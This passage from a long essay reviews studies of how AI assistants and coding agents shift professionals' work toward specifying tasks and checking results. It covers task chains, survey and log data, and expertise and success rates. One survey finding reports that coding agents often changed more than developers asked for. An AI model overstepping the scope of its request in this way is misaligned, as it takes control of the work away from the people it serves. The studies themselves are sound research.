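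A chain works only if every step in it does, so whether it saves the person time depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose the system gets each of three steps right with probability q, and the person has it try again after every failure. Specifying and checking one attempt takes 10 minutes, whether the attempt covers one step or all three. Done separately, the three steps take an average of 3 × 10/q minutes of the person's time. Done as a chain, they take 10/q³. If q is 90%, the separate steps take 33 minutes and the chain takes 14. If q is 50%, the separate steps take 60 minutes and the chain takes 80. The chain takes less time when q is above about 58%.

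A person can even lose a step they do better than the AI system when that step is part of a chain. In one of the paper's examples, the system succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person would finish that step faster by hand than with the system's help. Giving all three steps to the system still has the lowest cost, 15.6 instead of 35.4, because doing the middle step by hand would break the chain. At the coffee company, the analyst may be much better than any AI system at deciding what counts as a lost customer and still lose that step, because it comes between pulling the order records and calculating the rates.

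That conclusion generously assumes that the person who checks the last step always notices when an earlier one went wrong, and that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. A report that the company lost 4% of its customers looks as finished as a report that it lost 15%, so the manager may never ask for another attempt. Chaining therefore seems most likely to remove instructions about technical details, where a mistake tends to show up in the result. A company has more reason to keep a person involved in choices like the definition of a lost customer, or at least to settle them before the chain starts.

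Demirer and colleagues also show that better AI can change a job suddenly. In their two-step example, the AI at first does only the easier step. Just before it becomes reliable enough to do both in sequence, the person spends about 10 units of time on the job, 6 of them doing the harder step by hand. Just after, the person still spends about 10 units, but all of them go to specifying and checking. Further improvements reduce the number of failed attempts, and with a perfect system the person's time would fall to 4 units. In this model, specifying and checking can make up all of a person's work on a job while the time they require falls by about 60%.

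There is some evidence of chains in real work, but they seem to be short. Demirer and colleagues combined the O*NET task lists with records, published in 2025, of what people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. Runs of neighbouring tasks done with AI averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. Among similar tasks, those next to a task done with AI were also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so an AI model supplied the order. But runs were also longer than chance would produce in a set of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. The 1.45 figure is probably out of date. In Perplexity's 2026 data, the average request to Computer covered 3.8 O*NET tasks, compared with 2.4 for Search, although those tasks need not follow one another.

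People also write instructions for each other. When work passes from one employee to the next, someone has to explain what was done and why. If AI lets one person cover steps that used to take two, the company no longer needs that explanation. But AI can also draft the explanation, which makes it easier to divide work among more people. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

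### When explaining takes longer than doing

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked when they chose to work without one. Respondents could pick more than one reason. The most common, chosen by 59%, was that doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. About half (51%) wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. The 38% are describing f. Some of the 59% may be too, if they had short tasks in mind, but the survey did not ask about length. It also included only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up on agents because explaining things to them was too much trouble.

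Much of this effort comes after the agent has started. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of the developers said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. One complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

The survey also gives reason to doubt that f is fixed. It found that 55% of the developers had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. If checking time grows with the size of the task, checking takes up more time relative to specifying as tasks get larger. Suppose that 10 of the 16 minutes in the earlier example go on specifying and 6 on checking, and that specifying time stays the same while checking time rises in proportion to the number of steps.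 With m at 0.1, a 40-step task takes 20 minutes, half of which is specifying. A 400-step task takes 110 minutes, of which 60 are checking and 10, or 9%, are specifying.

Specifying would probably grow too, since a bigger job involves more choices. But a person can leave many of those choices to the agent, and then has to check them. As agents take on longer jobs, people's work could therefore become mostly checking, which may or may not pay as well as specifying.

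Many of the developers already find this part of the work hard. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

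People can thus lower f by checking less, and doing so may be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand over a task and how carefully to check the result. In its main example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system alone 65%. Handing over the task raises the success rate to 91% if the worker catches every error and redoes the work when it is wrong, but lowers it to 65% if the worker checks nothing. A worker who is bad at spotting errors may still prefer not to check, because checking takes effort and the company bears much of the loss from a failure. In the model, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can move a worker from doing the task by hand to handing it over and checking the result. Workers who hand tasks over with little or no checking are at least as well off as before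 AI, by their own reckoning, but the company may be worse off.

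## How AI assistants have changed professionals' use of time

If work is moving from doing tasks to specifying them, the change should be easiest to find among users of AI assistants, because most office workers have had assistants for longer than they have had agents. Researchers have followed some of these users for months and compared them with similar people who had no assistant. But the studies with the best measurements cover tools from 2022 to 2024, which could summarise an email thread or finish a piece of code but could not reliably take over a whole job.

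### How many people use AI, and for which tasks

In May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, workers saw the ten most important O\*NET tasks for their occupation and reported which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, a working paper with the same title).

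Fewer than 3% of tasks have an AI adoption rate above 50% among the people who perform them, and none has a rate above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. The task alone explains only about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it, while the task and the person together explain 44%. Some people may therefore spend their work weeks very differently than before, while the average for their profession has hardly changed.

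Professionals use AI heavily for execution, but many also use it for tasks close to problem translation. Of those who prepare research reports, 60.7% use AI for that work. The figure is 49.7% for investigating organisational or operational problems and 49.8% for evaluating whether projects are feasible. Only 7.9% of people who check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance use AI to do it. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and fear of liability may discourage its use for these checks.

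The survey does not cover how long a task takes or how much of it the AI system does. Many of the 49.7% may ask a chatbot a few questions and then investigate the problem themselves. Researchers would have to measure people's hours to learn how AI changes them.

### Two hours less email

The largest such measurement is a field experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,137 workers, about half of whom were randomly selected to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. For six months, the software logged how long each person spent in each program.

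Before the Copilot trial studied by Dillon and colleagues, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Among workers given access, the 80% who used Copilot spent about two hours less a week on email in the second half of the trial. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week over the whole trial, yet they answered roughly as many email threads as before. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. The researchers also detected no change in the quantity or mix of people's tasks.

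This is evidence against a large, automatic shift in what professionals do, but a smaller shift could have gone undetected because the logs recorded which program a person was using, not what the person was doing in it. Someone who stopped drafting reports and instead instructed Copilot and corrected its drafts would still have been working in Word. Regular users also gained about four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, but the logs don't show whether they spent this time on specifying, execution or something else.

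Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains much of the result. People can change how they handle their own inbox, but they need colleagues to agree before they can shorten meetings or divide writing duties differently. In this trial, the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers who had more close colleagues with Copilot did not show clearly different patterns, but even in that group an average of only 37% of close colleagues had the tool. If companies have to reorganise before people's tasks change, an experiment that gives licences to scattered individuals will underestimate the eventual change.

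### Programmers who did more programming

Another early study found the reverse of what the claim predicts. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied developers on GitHub from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub is a site where programmers store code and work on it together. It sells Copilot, an AI assistant that at that time ran on a model from the GPT-3 series and suggested code as the programmer typed. GitHub gave Copilot free to developers whose open-source projects ranked high enough on a secret list. The study compared developers just inside the cut-off with those just outside it, who should have been much the same in other respects.

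Among those with free access, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of recorded activity, from about 44%, while project management fell by 10 points, from about 40%. Project management here includes reviewing code that others submit, as well as raising and assigning issues, where people describe bugs and ask for new features. The category therefore includes a good deal of both specifying and checking, the work that is supposed to grow.

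The kind of tool probably explains why developers did more coding. GitHub's Copilot made each piece of code quicker to write, but the developer still had to write it. Hoffmann and colleagues model this as a drop in the effort coding takes, which leads people to do more of it. An agent that writes the code on its own removes those hours, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. Open-source developers are also unusually free to choose what they work on, though the results were similar for those who used a company email address.

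Kewenig and colleagues read the result as a move from joint work to solo work, not from directing to producing. The data fit this reading, since developers with free access to Copilot worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, compared with a baseline of 22. Someone who asks Copilot for help instead of a colleague no longer has to write up the problem on GitHub, so some of the work of specifying problems may have moved outside GitHub's public records.

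The size of the effect is hard to accept. By the paper's estimates, only about 16% of developers just inside the cut-off ever used Copilot, compared with 10% of those just outside. Even if all of those users had given up project management, its average share would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not 10. More developers took up Copilot in the second year, but the effect was strongest in the first. So something besides the developers' own use of Copilot must have contributed. The study also covers only public projects, while almost half of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the developer had no activity on public projects. The effect was in the same direction under two other methods of comparison.

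*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) looked at whole projects and found instead that Copilot increased both the amount of reviewing by core developers and the time spent on coordination. Both results can be true, because a developer with Copilot may do less reviewing while the few people responsible for the project have to review the extra code from everyone who uses it.

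### What workers report

Professionals' own accounts give more support to the claim that AI shifts their work toward problem translation. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. It was published in April 2025, so it covers tools from early that year at the latest. Participants described putting less effort into doing tasks and more into overseeing them. When they looked something up, they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. When they wrote something, they had less drafting to do but had to make the AI system's text fit their needs and standards. They also counted setting clear goals and refining prompts as part of their critical thinking, which suggests that some of their effort went into specifying what they wanted.

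Lee and colleagues first explained critical thinking to the participants with examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code. Because these examples all involve checking, they may have led people to remember doing more of it. Not everyone oversaw the AI system closely. People with more confidence in it reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more.

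Law and Varanasi (2025), in *Generative AI & Changing Work*, found similar accounts in 23 mostly qualitative studies that were published between 2022 and mid-2024 and covered 18 occupations. They call the new work "AI managerial labor", which includes explaining the overall goal to the system, giving it examples of the desired result, correcting its output and adjusting its settings. Some people came to see themselves as managers of the tools. But a graphic artist whose job had become handing ideas to an image generator and fixing its mistakes called the change "heartbreaking". The review included only studies in which changing work practices were a main theme, so it can't show how common this work is.

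### Why surveys and logs disagree

A survey about AI-assisted tasks and a log of the whole week can give different results even when both are accurate. Suppose an analyst spends 5 hours of a 40-hour week on reports, 4 of them writing and 1 checking. With an assistant, the reports take 3 hours: 0.5 on instructions, 1 on writing and 1.5 on checking. Specifying and checking have risen from 20% to 67% of the time spent on reports, so the analyst would truthfully say that the work has moved from producing to overseeing. But they take up only one more hour of the week than before. A log like Microsoft's would show two fewer hours in Word but none of the other changes.

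Lee and colleagues also asked about effort, which is different from time. Ten minutes spent hunting for an error in someone else's figures can feel like more work than an hour of routine typing. An analysis of real conversations cited by Kewenig and colleagues concluded that users overestimate how much they contribute. It credited the AI system with 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped the user's goal. People may remember specifying parts of a goal when they had agreed to the AI's suggestions.

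Logs can also misrepresent the work people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published records of how people use Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Measures of which tasks people use AI for correlated weakly across the four sources, below 0.4 for every pair. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations counted as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes this task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause is drafting a contract, but someone who sees only the conversation will probably call it editing. This may also have inflated Perplexity's figure for requests outside the user's occupation, because generic tasks like editing are often officially listed under other occupations.

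This is a serious limitation for studying problem translation. "Change the cut-off to three months" might be a formatting request, or it might change how a company defines a lost customer. Readers may not be able to tell which from the text alone, though the records of coding agents at least show what the system did next.

### Handing over one step or the whole task

Recording people while they work avoids some of these problems. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers to do 16 tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page, with three to each task. The researchers recorded every click and keystroke, along with images of the screen, and let the freelancers use whatever tools they liked. This is the study that PPC Land contrasted with Perplexity's.

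Freelancers who used AI for a single step, such as getting ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, and otherwise did the task in much the same way. Those who relied on AI for the whole task were 17.7% slower, and their work changed from building things to reviewing and debugging what the AI had built. The shift that Lee's participants described therefore also appears in people's behaviour, at least when they hand over the whole task, with the most visible increase in checking.

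The slowdown itself is weak evidence. Only 24.5% of the recordings, from about 12 people, involved AI. About three of those people handed over a whole task, and the rest used AI for single steps. The three chose to hand over the task, and Wang and colleagues note that people who did so tended to know less about the task, so they might have been slow without AI too. The recordings date from 2025 at the latest, so newer AI may leave less to debug, but people still have to check its work to find out.

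The recordings also show why it is hard to measure how much time people spend specifying a problem. People often went back to the instructions partway through a task, especially a long one. Wang and colleagues suggest that doing so may have helped people clarify ambiguous instructions before starting the next step. Someone who works this way translates the problem a little at a time, while appearing only to carry out the task.

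### Supervising instead of doing

Some companies have begun to change people's roles deliberately. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that professional and technical workers increasingly oversee and analyse a process rather than carry it out by hand. This is a bigger change than Dillon and colleagues saw in 2023 and 2024, and may reflect both better tools and the company-wide changes that their experiment lacked. But the MIT study describes what companies ask of workers rather than how workers spend their hours, and companies experimenting with AI may not be typical.

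The companies used AI for three purposes. Some wanted to clear away simple tasks that kept people from more valuable work, and others wanted to help newcomers do complex tasks in an unfamiliar field. The third purpose was to predict what specialists would say, based on their past writing, in work that would normally require consulting several of them. This weakens problem translation, because asking specialists what they need is one of the main ways to find out what the problem is. At the coffee company, an AI system could predict the finance department's view of a discount from its old reports, and the manager might never have the conversation in which finance mentions that the small offices lose money.

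People have long supervised automated processes, and the pay and quality of these jobs vary widely. Nuclear power plant operators do intense work that is widely considered interesting and well paid. Factory workers who watch over automated machines often earn less, and employers have more trouble filling their jobs. *Humans in the Loop* finds a similar range emerging around generative AI, from tedious review of generated content to the more skilled work of interpreting results and working out what went wrong. Companies and their employees had considerable freedom in how they used the tools. A professional who moves from doing the work to supervising it could therefore end up in either kind of job, depending partly on how the employer designs it.

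## Who makes the decisions when an AI agent does the work

Records of coding agents include both the person's requests and the agent's actions, so a reader can often tell who made a given choice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's own agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Most sessions involved writing, fixing or running software, but by April about a fifth produced data analysis or written documents.

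### People plan, agents execute

An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. They sent about four prompts in a typical session, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each.

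Planning in this sense is close to problem translation, so these figures fit the claim that people who work with agents mostly specify what needs to be done. But as with working hours, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a larger amount. If a job involves 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, then at Anthropic's averages a person with an agent makes 7 of the planning decisions and 6 of the execution decisions. Planning rises from 25% to 54% of the person's decisions, even though the agent has taken over 3 of the 10 planning decisions. The averages also cover seven months in which the models improved, so the agent's share of planning could have grown during that time without the averages showing it.

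The boundary between the two kinds of decision is blurry. If the coffee company's manager asks about lost customers and the agent writes a query that counts closed accounts, the query settles what "lost" means, even though it looks like a choice about code. A model reading the log might count it as execution or miss it. Joint planning is also hard to classify. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) drafted plans with their agents, partly to reduce reviewing and repairs later. When a developer picks one of three approaches the agent offers, the developer has made the decision, but the agent thought of the options.

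An independent survey gives more detail. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed 171 developers who use coding agents, asking who should do each of 19 activities. These are some of the answers, collected in August and September 2026.

| Activity | Only or mainly the human | Both about equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
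| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Writing and improving task descriptions | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Reviewing a change for problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
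| Implementing a change and testing it | 15% | 19% | 66% |

The developers want to set the goal and the test of success themselves, but they are willing to share much of the work in between. Ververs and colleagues had expected them to keep two more activities, judging which information matters and splitting up the work, because four prominent early users of coding agents had done so in 2025. The developers' answers contradicted only these two predictions. If the change is real, agents have taken on a role in the middle steps of problem translation within about a year.

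The respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from LinkedIn groups, and most worked in Germany, so the percentages are rough. Ververs and colleagues also asked who *should* do each activity, and people don't always do what they think they should. Nearly all respondents agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. That may be why developers keep the decision to ship, whether or not they are better judges of the code than the agent. More than a third said they trust their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks.

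### Expertise and success

Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, from novice to expert. The rating measured knowledge of the subject, not programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules an account reconciliation script must follow and noticing the month-end case it gets wrong.

A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's goal as met and the log contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. By a looser standard that includes partial success, the figures were 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for the others. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without having produced any code 19% of the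 time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic adjusted these figures for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject and the month.

Users' occupations mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than software professionals, though they may be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

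Taken at face value, this is some of the best evidence that problem translation matters, but the link between expertise and success is partly built into the expertise rating. People who understood the problem succeeded about twice as often as people who did not, while training in programming made little difference. Claude rated expertise by how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. If two accountants know equally much but one is in a hurry and types a single vague line, that accountant will probably get a lower rating and a worse result, and the session will appear to show that expertise matters. A user whom Claude keeps correcting will also look like a novice, and frequent corrections are a sign that the work is going badly.

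The safer conclusion is that precise directions and good corrections are associated with success. It is less clear how much knowledge of the field they require. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, and experts gained only a little more. If a working grasp of the subject is nearly enough, many people may know enough to direct an agent well, which would be good for them but would make the skill less scarce.

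Anthropic has an interest in showing that people in every occupation can succeed with its product, much as Yang and colleagues had with Perplexity's. It also left out non-interactive use, where nobody steers the agent as it works, though it calls this a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those runs, so 70% is probably too high for Claude Code as a whole. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the results afterwards. In an analysis of 6,000 other coding sessions, cited in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final saved changes.

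### What developers ask agents to do

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago has led one study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and worked with the company on another. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, gives the main results of the first study, which used data from 1,000 organisations. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, organisations that already used the editor merged 39% more changes into their shared code each week, relative to organisations that did not use it. Developers did not have to undo significantly more changes than before.

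That comparison involved 24 organisations with Cursor and only 8 without. Another study, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), found that Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. That added complexity could easily go undetected in a count of undone changes.

Sarkar also found that experienced developers were more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking for any code. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for every 6.6 years of experience, or about 5 points between a beginner and someone with twenty years of experience. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience also accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, less experienced developers had accepted more. One explanation is that an agent, unlike autocomplete, needs a specification, and experienced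 people write better ones.

That explanation is plausible, but acceptance is a poor measure of how well someone specifies a task. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did. The more likely reason seems to be that they asked for easier things or noticed fewer mistakes, though they might be better at telling an agent what software to write. Many users also didn't plan first. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), nearly two thirds of first messages were requests to implement something. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites an analysis of 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions, which found that developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went.

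The later study followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, an article by Melas-Kyriazi on Cursor's website, reports that messages about documentation rose by 62%, about architecture (how the parts of a program fit together) by 52%, and about code review by 51%. Messages about styling user interfaces rose by only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi concludes that as AI gets better at writing code, the developer's job shifts to managing what it writes.

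The mix of messages changed less than these growth rates suggest, because the average user sent 44% more messages overall. If Cursor counted every category the same way, a category that grew by 52% would go from 10% of messages to about 10.6%. From the same starting share, documentation would rise to about 11.3% and styling would fall to about 8%.

A more basic problem is that these messages are requests to the AI. A developer who asks for a code review might be reading more code than ever and want a second opinion, or might have stopped reading it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out that asking an agent to check its work is an act of communication and doesn't show what the developer did or understood. In the 11,579 sessions, developers handed the agent some of the work of understanding and validating code. So a 52% rise in messages about architecture could equally mean that developers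 are keeping architecture for themselves or that they have begun handing it to the agent.

Records of what developers did in their projects are more informative. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed 2,305 developers on GitHub for 33 weeks around May 2025, when GitHub introduced an agent that could take on whole tasks. Developers who delegated to it did more work on new things without doing less on what already existed. They also moved into roles that called for more initiative and oversight. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly the reverse for GitHub's early autocomplete tool, which would make sense if the effect depends on whether a tool helps with a step or takes over the task. However, part of the change in roles may simply result from delegating, since anyone who hands a task to an agent and reviews the result is acting as a manager and a reviewer.

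### Where the work slows down

Developers can also merge more changes without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, and then agents that work alone. (Demirer also co-wrote the model of task chains discussed earlier.) They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same period were probably using AI privately.

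Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes, and 2.5 times as many pull requests, which are changes submitted for review. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made only 1.3 times as many releases, so most of the increase in activity did not carry through to versions that users could install.

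Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with effort at the new stage, such as reviewing the code or putting together a release. If the earlier stage produces A times as much while effort at the new stage stays the same, output at the new stage grows by a factor of

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

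Here θ is the percentage by which the new stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can make up for a lack of effort at the new one. The growth that Demirer and colleagues measured at each stage is consistent with a low σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5. If agents double the amount of code, the next stage produces 21% more, and even unlimited code would raise its output by only 26%. Most of the benefit comes from the first doubling because after that the people at the next stage are fully occupied. In practice the limit is less strict, because real developers would move some of their time from writing to reviewing, which the formula ignores.

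The measured bottleneck is mostly in reviewing, merging and releasing code after it is written, rather than in specifying what it should do. This fits Wu and colleagues' survey, in which developers had trouble keeping up with review. Some of this work also needs little judgement. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer says that some bottlenecks are "technical and mechanical tasks" that AI doesn't do well. A better agent could take over those tasks without anyone getting better at defining problems.

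The number of releases also understates what developers finished if each release now contains more. A team that publishes a new version on the first of every month still makes twelve releases a year, even if each has three times as many improvements. The study starts measuring at lines of code, so it can't measure a bottleneck in deciding what to build.

Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps became more common from mid-2025, especially at Apple and Chrome, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. They suggest that the extra apps may be of low quality, or that people take time to discover them. Another possibility is that many of the apps work well but solve problems that few people have. If so, choosing the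 right problem has become more important, but the data can't separate this explanation from the others.

### Whose knowledge counts

If people remain responsible for the goal and the final check, it matters what they need to know to do either well. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) avoided the circularity in Anthropic's rating by asking people about their expertise before they started. In the study, published in October, 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They all used the same agent, and the company had once set the same task for job applicants.

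The data did not record who had left, so the participants had to construct a stand-in, which is the same kind of problem as defining a lost customer. Given only the written task, the agent tended to build its stand-in from the same measures it then used to make predictions. At the coffee company, this would be like defining a departing customer as one whose orders have fallen by half, then predicting departures from the size of recent orders. The predictions would look excellent because they would only repeat the definition.

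Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed. Four of the 11 were among the eight participants Ma and colleagues classed as experts. Expertise helped, but not reliably. Experts' work scored 59% for validity, compared with 50% for novices' work. On questions about what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three experts scored zero. One of these had handed everything to several agents and run out of time before looking at the result.

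Experts and novices also tended to divide the work with the agent differently. The four people who both steered the method themselves and criticised the agent's output in detail were all experts. Novices more often pasted in the task and left the agent to frame the problem. One novice did this because they had nothing to add, explaining that with an opinion from earlier learning, "I would have given it a lot more inputs."

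Participants who understood their work well submitted notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Two designers delivered everything the task asked for but could not answer any questions about how their model worked. The time limit exaggerates this conflict between understanding and finishing the work, since job applicants had several days. But an employer who judges people by how much they deliver in an afternoon would have preferred the designers.

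This also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's measure of success. A flawed model that runs, has a reported accuracy of 90% and satisfies its user would probably count as a verified success. If the mistake is in the definition, the log may show no sign of it, and the measure will understate the value of an expert who would have caught it. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one in the expertise rating, and nobody knows which is larger.

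Participants judged their own involvement poorly. Seven of the 12 novices had said they would usually play a larger part in such work than they did, and none had said a smaller one. For the same reason, surveys like the one by Ververs and colleagues may overstate how much people decide, though the participants here were doing an unfamiliar task under time pressure, which is not typical of normal work. Those who trusted AI more were also more confident in their results, but their results were no better. The study included only 20 people, all from one company, so these findings are suggestive at best.

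*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI can replace knowledge of a field, looking at planning and execution separately. Three groups of employees at IG, a British financial technology company, were asked to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Web analysts regularly did this work. Marketing specialists did related work but did not normally write articles, and data scientists and software developers had no background in either kind of work. Randomly selected participants could use IG's AI tools. *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* reports that executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

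In the planning stage, participants set out the article's structure, keywords and main points. The web analysts did this best without AI, but the three groups' plans were statistically indistinguishable when they used it. In the writing stage, AI brought the marketing specialists up to the analysts' level, but it didn't do the same for the data scientists and developers. The "wall" in the title is the point at which people are too far from a field for AI to make up the difference.

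This seems to contradict the strong claim, since AI removed the specialists' advantage in the work before execution but left them some advantage in execution. Bojinov worked on the experiment, and in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* he and Candelon draw almost the opposite lesson from Ono's (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026). They advise companies to let mixed teams come up with ideas and to leave execution to people who know the field.

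But planning an article is only a small part of problem translation. Someone had already decided that the website needed an article, and outlines tend to follow a template. No participant had to ask whether customers would read it or whether the company's real problem was something else. In the writing stage, those with AI mostly judged and edited a draft, which is closer to checking than to execution. The data scientists and developers treated the article like technical documentation. They cut passages that sounded like marketing, made the text too short to do well in search engines and removed the lines that invite readers to act. One admitted that they had "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

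They lacked a sense of what a good article does for the company, which is the test of success. Knowledge of the field may therefore matter more for recognising a good result than for producing a reasonable plan. The experiment was very small, as the workplace publication Charter pointed out, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the plans. IG's tools also date from 2025 at the latest, and a current model would probably write a better draft. But if a company gives the last word to an editor who takes out the parts that work, the published article may still be worse than the unedited draft.

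## Whether AI systems can do the translating themselves

In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, people make about 70% of the planning decisions. This may be because AI systems make those decisions badly, or because people haven't tried delegating more of them.

Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, argues that humans have a lasting role because an AI system can work on a problem without knowing what the real problem is in a particular organisation. Someone who knows the field therefore has to frame the problem, check the answer and watch what happens when the organisation acts on it. What they see helps them define the next problem.

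In most companies, much of the necessary knowledge isn't in any document, clients don't know what they want until they see it, and somebody has to answer for the result. People who think a professional has to do the translating usually give these three reasons, but their conclusion doesn't follow.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

AI systems can learn some tacit knowledge from examples. Ide and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that this knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, so a machine can apply it even though people still can't read it. A company can also run many copies of the model at once, while an expert can be in only one place at a time.

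Ide and Talamàs assume this as the starting point of an economic model; it is not a finding about problem translation. They also assume that every AI agent knows the same things, whichever company uses it. That assumption fits widely shared knowledge, such as an experienced analyst's sense that a month is too short to measure customer losses, better than it fits private knowledge, such as what the coffee company's owner promised a large client last spring.

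A company could give the agent its emails, contracts and meeting notes, but the agent would still have to find what matters in them. An experiment in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this was hard for GPT-5. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, and its instructions are normally precise. For this experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions, and struggled in particular to work out the context.

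Huang and colleagues found the same difficulty with 2026 models. When the context was vague or missing, agents succeeded in only 24% of runs, compared with 76.5% when the instructions were complete. They also processed about 67,000 more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, some of which probably came from searching through possible data sources.

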